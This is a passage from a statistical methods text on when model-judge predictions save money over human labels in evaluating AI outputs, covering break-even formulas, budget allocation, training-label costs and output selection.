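Suppose an evaluation would need 1,000 labels without predictions, ρ² is 0.5, and a prediction costs a hundredth as much as a label. The cheapest design uses 550 labels and 5,500 predictions. The predictions cost as much as 55 labels, so the total cost is that of 605 labels, a saving of 39.5%. If a prediction costs a tenth as much as a label, the cheapest design uses 658 labels and 2,081 predictions, and the saving falls to 13%.

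The weight matters more when predictions are expensive. The simpler weight λ = Cov(A, Â)/σf² is best only if unlabelled answers are unlimited. With this weight, the variance has N, the number of unlabelled answers, in place of M, so predictions on labelled answers don't help to estimate the average prediction. The relative cost becomes

(√((1 − ρ²)(1 + r)) + ρ√r)²

At ρ² = 0.5, the saving is then 39% for r = 0.01 but only 7% for r = 0.1. The table below uses the better weight.

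| ρ² | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% saved | 4% saved | 10% extra cost |
| 0.3 | 27% saved | 21% saved | 2% extra cost |
| 0.5 | 47% saved | 40% saved | 13% saved |
| 0.8 | 77% saved | 71% saved | 47% saved |

Predictions reduce the total cost only if

ρ² > 4r/(1 + r)²

This threshold is 0.004 for r = 0.001, 0.04 for r = 0.01 and 0.33 for r = 0.1. It doesn't depend on the target precision, because greater precision raises the cost of both designs by the same factor.

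In the translation study *Beyond Prompts*, a judgement from a professional cost about $4.89 and one from a language model cost between 0.2 and 17 cents, so the cost ratio r was at most 0.035. At those prices, almost any useful prediction would save money. A judgement from an annotator without translation training cost about 65 to 69 cents. Compared with that, the most expensive model would save money only if ρ² were above about 0.65.

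These formulas assume that the team knows ρ² and the best weight, already has as many unlabelled answers as it wants, and pays a constant price for each label and prediction. If the team has to generate new answers to get more predictions, that cost belongs in r, and so does the cost of the 19 extra answers per question that Gui and colleagues' features require. The formulas leave out the labels used to fit the predictor.

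### Dividing a budget between two raters

Angelopoulos and colleagues solve the same problem for items that arrive one at a time. Every item gets a cheap rating, and some also get an expensive one. If all items have the same chance of an expensive rating, the best chance is

√(r × MSE / (σA² − MSE))

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two ratings. For calibrated predictions with ρ² = 0.5 and r = 0.01, this is 10%, the same as the 550 labels for 5,500 predictions above.

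Under the rule, a team sends every item to the expensive rater once the MSE reaches σA²/(1 + r). This test is lenient on the cheap rater because it is based on the assumption that the team buys a cheap rating for every item anyway. With calibrated predictions, ρ² = 0.2 and r = 0.1, following the rule leads to a mixture that costs 7% more than using the expensive rater alone. A team should therefore check the threshold in the previous section first.

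When the chance of sending an item to the expensive rater can vary between items, Angelopoulos and colleagues set it with the square-root rule from active inference. They add a cutoff above which every item goes to that rater, because the formula could otherwise give a probability above 1.

They tested both policies by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, using pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone. Both ratings in this test came from models rather than people. The expensive one was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash evaluations, and the cheap one came from a Gemma-3 4B model fine-tuned to predict Gemini's verdicts on other models' answers. The budget excluded the labels used for fine-tuning.

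The gains were smaller when there was no related data and the first 200 items had to be labeled to set up the policy. In one such test, people judged whether an answer was correct and supported by a cited document. The active policy did only slightly better than giving every item the same chance of getting a human label. A policy given the cheap rater's true errors did much better, so poor estimates of those errors were part of the reason for the small gain.

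In *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for the statistical software library glide, an evaluator has $6,000 to estimate how often a chatbot makes things up. A human label costs $10 and a judge's label costs 5 cents. The evaluator first gets both labels for 150 conversations, which takes a quarter of the budget, and uses them to set the labelling rate. The final estimate uses 575 human labels and 4,819 judge labels. In the one simulated run, its interval was about as narrow as 850 human labels would give, though the whole budget would have bought only 600 human labels.

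### Break-even prices with newer models

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated break-even prices for newer models. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged one another's answers to up to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, making 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. The answer key stood in for human labels. For each pair, the researchers asked whether using labels to measure the judge's error rates would give a more precise estimate than using them simply to check a random sample of answers.

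Using a judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and model. The largest saving came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where checking answers directly would take 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would take four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so marking every answer correct would have been almost as accurate as this judge.

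At October 2026 judge prices, the six successful pairs would save money only if a human label cost more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. The highest figures are for judges that barely reduce the number of labels, so each label has to be expensive for the saving to cover the judge's fees. On MMMU-Pro, which combines questions with images, no pair reduced the number of labels, so the judge would not save money however much a label cost.

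Predicted scores could save more labels than these results suggest, because Choi and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen correction, which wastes much of the information in the labels. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of incorrect ones, and 70.0% of its verdicts were right. Those figures imply that about 41% of the answers were correct and that ρ² was about 0.20. Rogan–Gladen would then need about four times as many labels as direct checking, while PPI++ would need about a fifth fewer than direct checking. PPI++ would reduce the total cost if a human label cost more than about 18 times as much as a GPT-5.5 verdict.

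The comparison favours the judge in another respect, because it assumes that the team can label the best mix of correct and incorrect answers for measuring the error rates. Nobody knows which answers are incorrect until someone has checked them, and the study doesn't count the work of finding them.

A judge should also be compared with information that takes almost no extra work to collect. Choi and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer. Grouping GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by that confidence and labelling 200 of them in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 points. Without grouping, 200 labels would give an error of about 2.8 points, so the stated confidence alone saved about a fifth of the labels.

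### Labels used for training

A predictor fitted to human labels has to save more labels than it uses. Suppose 1,000 labels would be enough without predictions, and a predictor fitted to 200 labels has a ρ² of 0.3. The estimate then needs 700 labels, but the 200 used for fitting bring the total to 900, so the saving is 10% instead of 30%. In general, a predictor fitted to T labels is worth fitting only if the evaluation would need more than T/ρ² labels without it, which is about 667 here.

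By the same calculation, another 200 training labels would be worthwhile only if they raised ρ² from 0.3 to at least 0.5, because otherwise they would save fewer labels than they used.

This calculation uses the training labels only for training, but they are also human judgements of the team's answers. If the team chose them at random, it can average them separately and combine that average with the PPI++ estimate, weighting each by its precision. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this with the 200 labels they used to set up their policy, and the combined estimate remains unbiased. In the example, the training labels provide the precision of 200 labels, so the other labels need to provide the precision of only 800, which takes 0.7 × 800 = 560 labels.

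With cross-fitting, the total falls to about 700 if the predictors still have a ρ² of 0.3. Their ρ² may be slightly higher, since with five groups each predictor is trained on 560 labels instead of 200.

| Use of the labels | Training only | Correcting the estimate | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels for fitting only | 200 | 700 | 900 | 100 |
| 200 labels for fitting, then averaged in | 0 | 760 | 760 | 240 |
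| Cross-fitting | 0 | about 700 | about 700 | about 300 |

The second row counts all 760 labels as contributing to the estimate, although 200 of them do so without predictions.

Reusing a predictor spreads its training labels over several evaluations. Suppose a team runs five evaluations that would each need 1,000 labels without a predictor. If it fits the predictor once on 200 separate labels, and each evaluation then needs 700 fresh labels for its own correction, the total is 200 + 5 × 700, or 3,700 labels instead of 5,000. That saves 26%, close to the 30% given by ρ² before the training labels are counted.

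This works only if the predictor stays useful. If ρ² is 0.3 for the first model but 0.1 for the next four, the five evaluations need 4,500 labels including training, and the saving drops to 10%. Chaganty and colleagues found that metrics learned from human judgements worked less well on systems outside their training data. Benchmark prediction also saved much less for models stronger than those it was trained on. The Chatbot Arena test above was more encouraging, but both of its raters were language models.

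### The cost of selecting outputs

Selection saves money in a different way. Each answer the procedure releases is one that nobody has to read, but some releases are wrong. Let h be the cost of reading an answer and L the loss from releasing an unacceptable one. Compared with reading everything, and assuming that readers make no mistakes, the net gain is

h × (answers released) − L × (wrong releases) − (cost of extra labels and predictions)

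If a share α of the released answers is wrong, selection breaks even when α = h/L, ignoring the last term. If each reading costs h = $5 and each wrong release costs L = $50, the break-even error rate is 10%.

Setting the FDR limit to 10% for that reason would be a mistake. Answers near the cutoff are worse than average, so releasing some of them would lose money even though releasing the best ones would make money. The team should release an answer only if its own chance of being unacceptable is below h/L.

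The earlier example with normally distributed scores had 1,000 untested answers, 70% of them aligned, and two predictors with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.92. With the better predictor and an FDR limit of 10%, about 42% of the answers at the cutoff are unaligned. Reading an answer at the cutoff costs $5, while releasing it unread loses $21 on average. The table compares the 10% limit with the most profitable cutoff for each predictor, assuming there are enough labels to find that cutoff.

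| Predictor | Cutoff | Released | Wrong | Error rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.76 | 10% limit | 306 | 31 | 10% | $0 |
| AUROC 0.76 | Most profitable | 148 | 10 | 6.5% | $260 |
| AUROC 0.92 | 10% limit | 698 | 70 | 10% | $0 |
| AUROC 0.92 | Most profitable | 453 | 14 | 3.1% | $1,560 |

At the 10% limit, the better predictor releases more than twice as many answers but makes no more money, because the extra losses cancel the extra savings. It makes more money only when the limit is stricter.

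The labels cost nothing extra if the team draws them at random from the batch it wants to release, because its readers would have had to read those answers anyway. Labels from elsewhere are a fixed cost, which comes to $2,500 for 500 labels at $5 each. The better predictor gains about $1.56 per answer, so it would recover this after roughly 1,600 answers. The weaker one would need almost 10,000. Predictions at 5 cents each would cost another $50 per 1,000 answers, which is minor for the better predictor but a fifth of the weaker one's gain.

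Selection also needs enough calibration labels for the team's chosen limit. Because of the minimum selection size, releasing a share s of a batch requires at least about 1/(αs) calibration labels. The most profitable cutoff for the better predictor needs at least 70, and several times as many to work reliably. If a wrong release cost $5,000 instead of $50, the most profitable cutoff would release only about 15 answers in 1,000, and certifying their error rate would take more than 100,000 labels, so the team should read every answer instead.

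If nobody will read the rejected answers, the team gains the value of a usable answer when it releases a good one, instead of saving the cost of a reading. If a good answer is worth $2 and a bad one costs $50, the team should release answers whose chance of being bad is below 2/52, or about 3.8%.

### Deciding after a pilot

A small pilot with human labels on a random sample can show whether predictions are likely to be worth their cost, but it won't measure ρ² precisely. If ρ² is 0.30 in a pilot of 100 labels and the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.45. That is precise enough when a prediction costs a hundredth as much as a label, because ρ² only has to exceed 0.04. When a prediction costs a tenth as much, the threshold rises to 0.33, which is inside the interval, so the pilot can't show whether predictions are worth their cost.

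The pilot should measure whatever limits the intended use. For replacing labels, the saving must also cover the sample that sets the threshold.

| Use | What to measure in the pilot | When to use predictions | When to use human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting outputs | Error rate at each score level, cost of a reading, loss from a wrong release | Many answers have a chance of error below h/L | Losses are hundreds of times the cost of a reading, or the batch is small |
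| Estimating an average | ρ² on labels not used for fitting, and r | ρ² is clearly above 4r/(1 + r)², and the saving exceeds any labels used only for training | Labels are cheap, or the team needs only a few dozen |
| Comparing two systems | ρ² between the differences in human and predicted scores | The same test as for an average, using this ρ² | Predictions follow the difficulty of the question but not the difference between systems |
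| Testing a failure rate | Share of the judge's flags that are real failures | Failures are fairly common and most flags are right | The limit is around 1% or lower and most flags are false alarms |
| Choosing what people label | Differences in human scores between groups with different predicted scores | Groups differ clearly; start with proportional sampling | Human scores look the same in every group |
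| Replacing labels | Errors among the judge's most confident labels, by topic and by system | Every item needs a label, the dataset has thousands of items, and some errors are acceptable | The dataset has only a few hundred items, or errors concentrated in one group would do harm |
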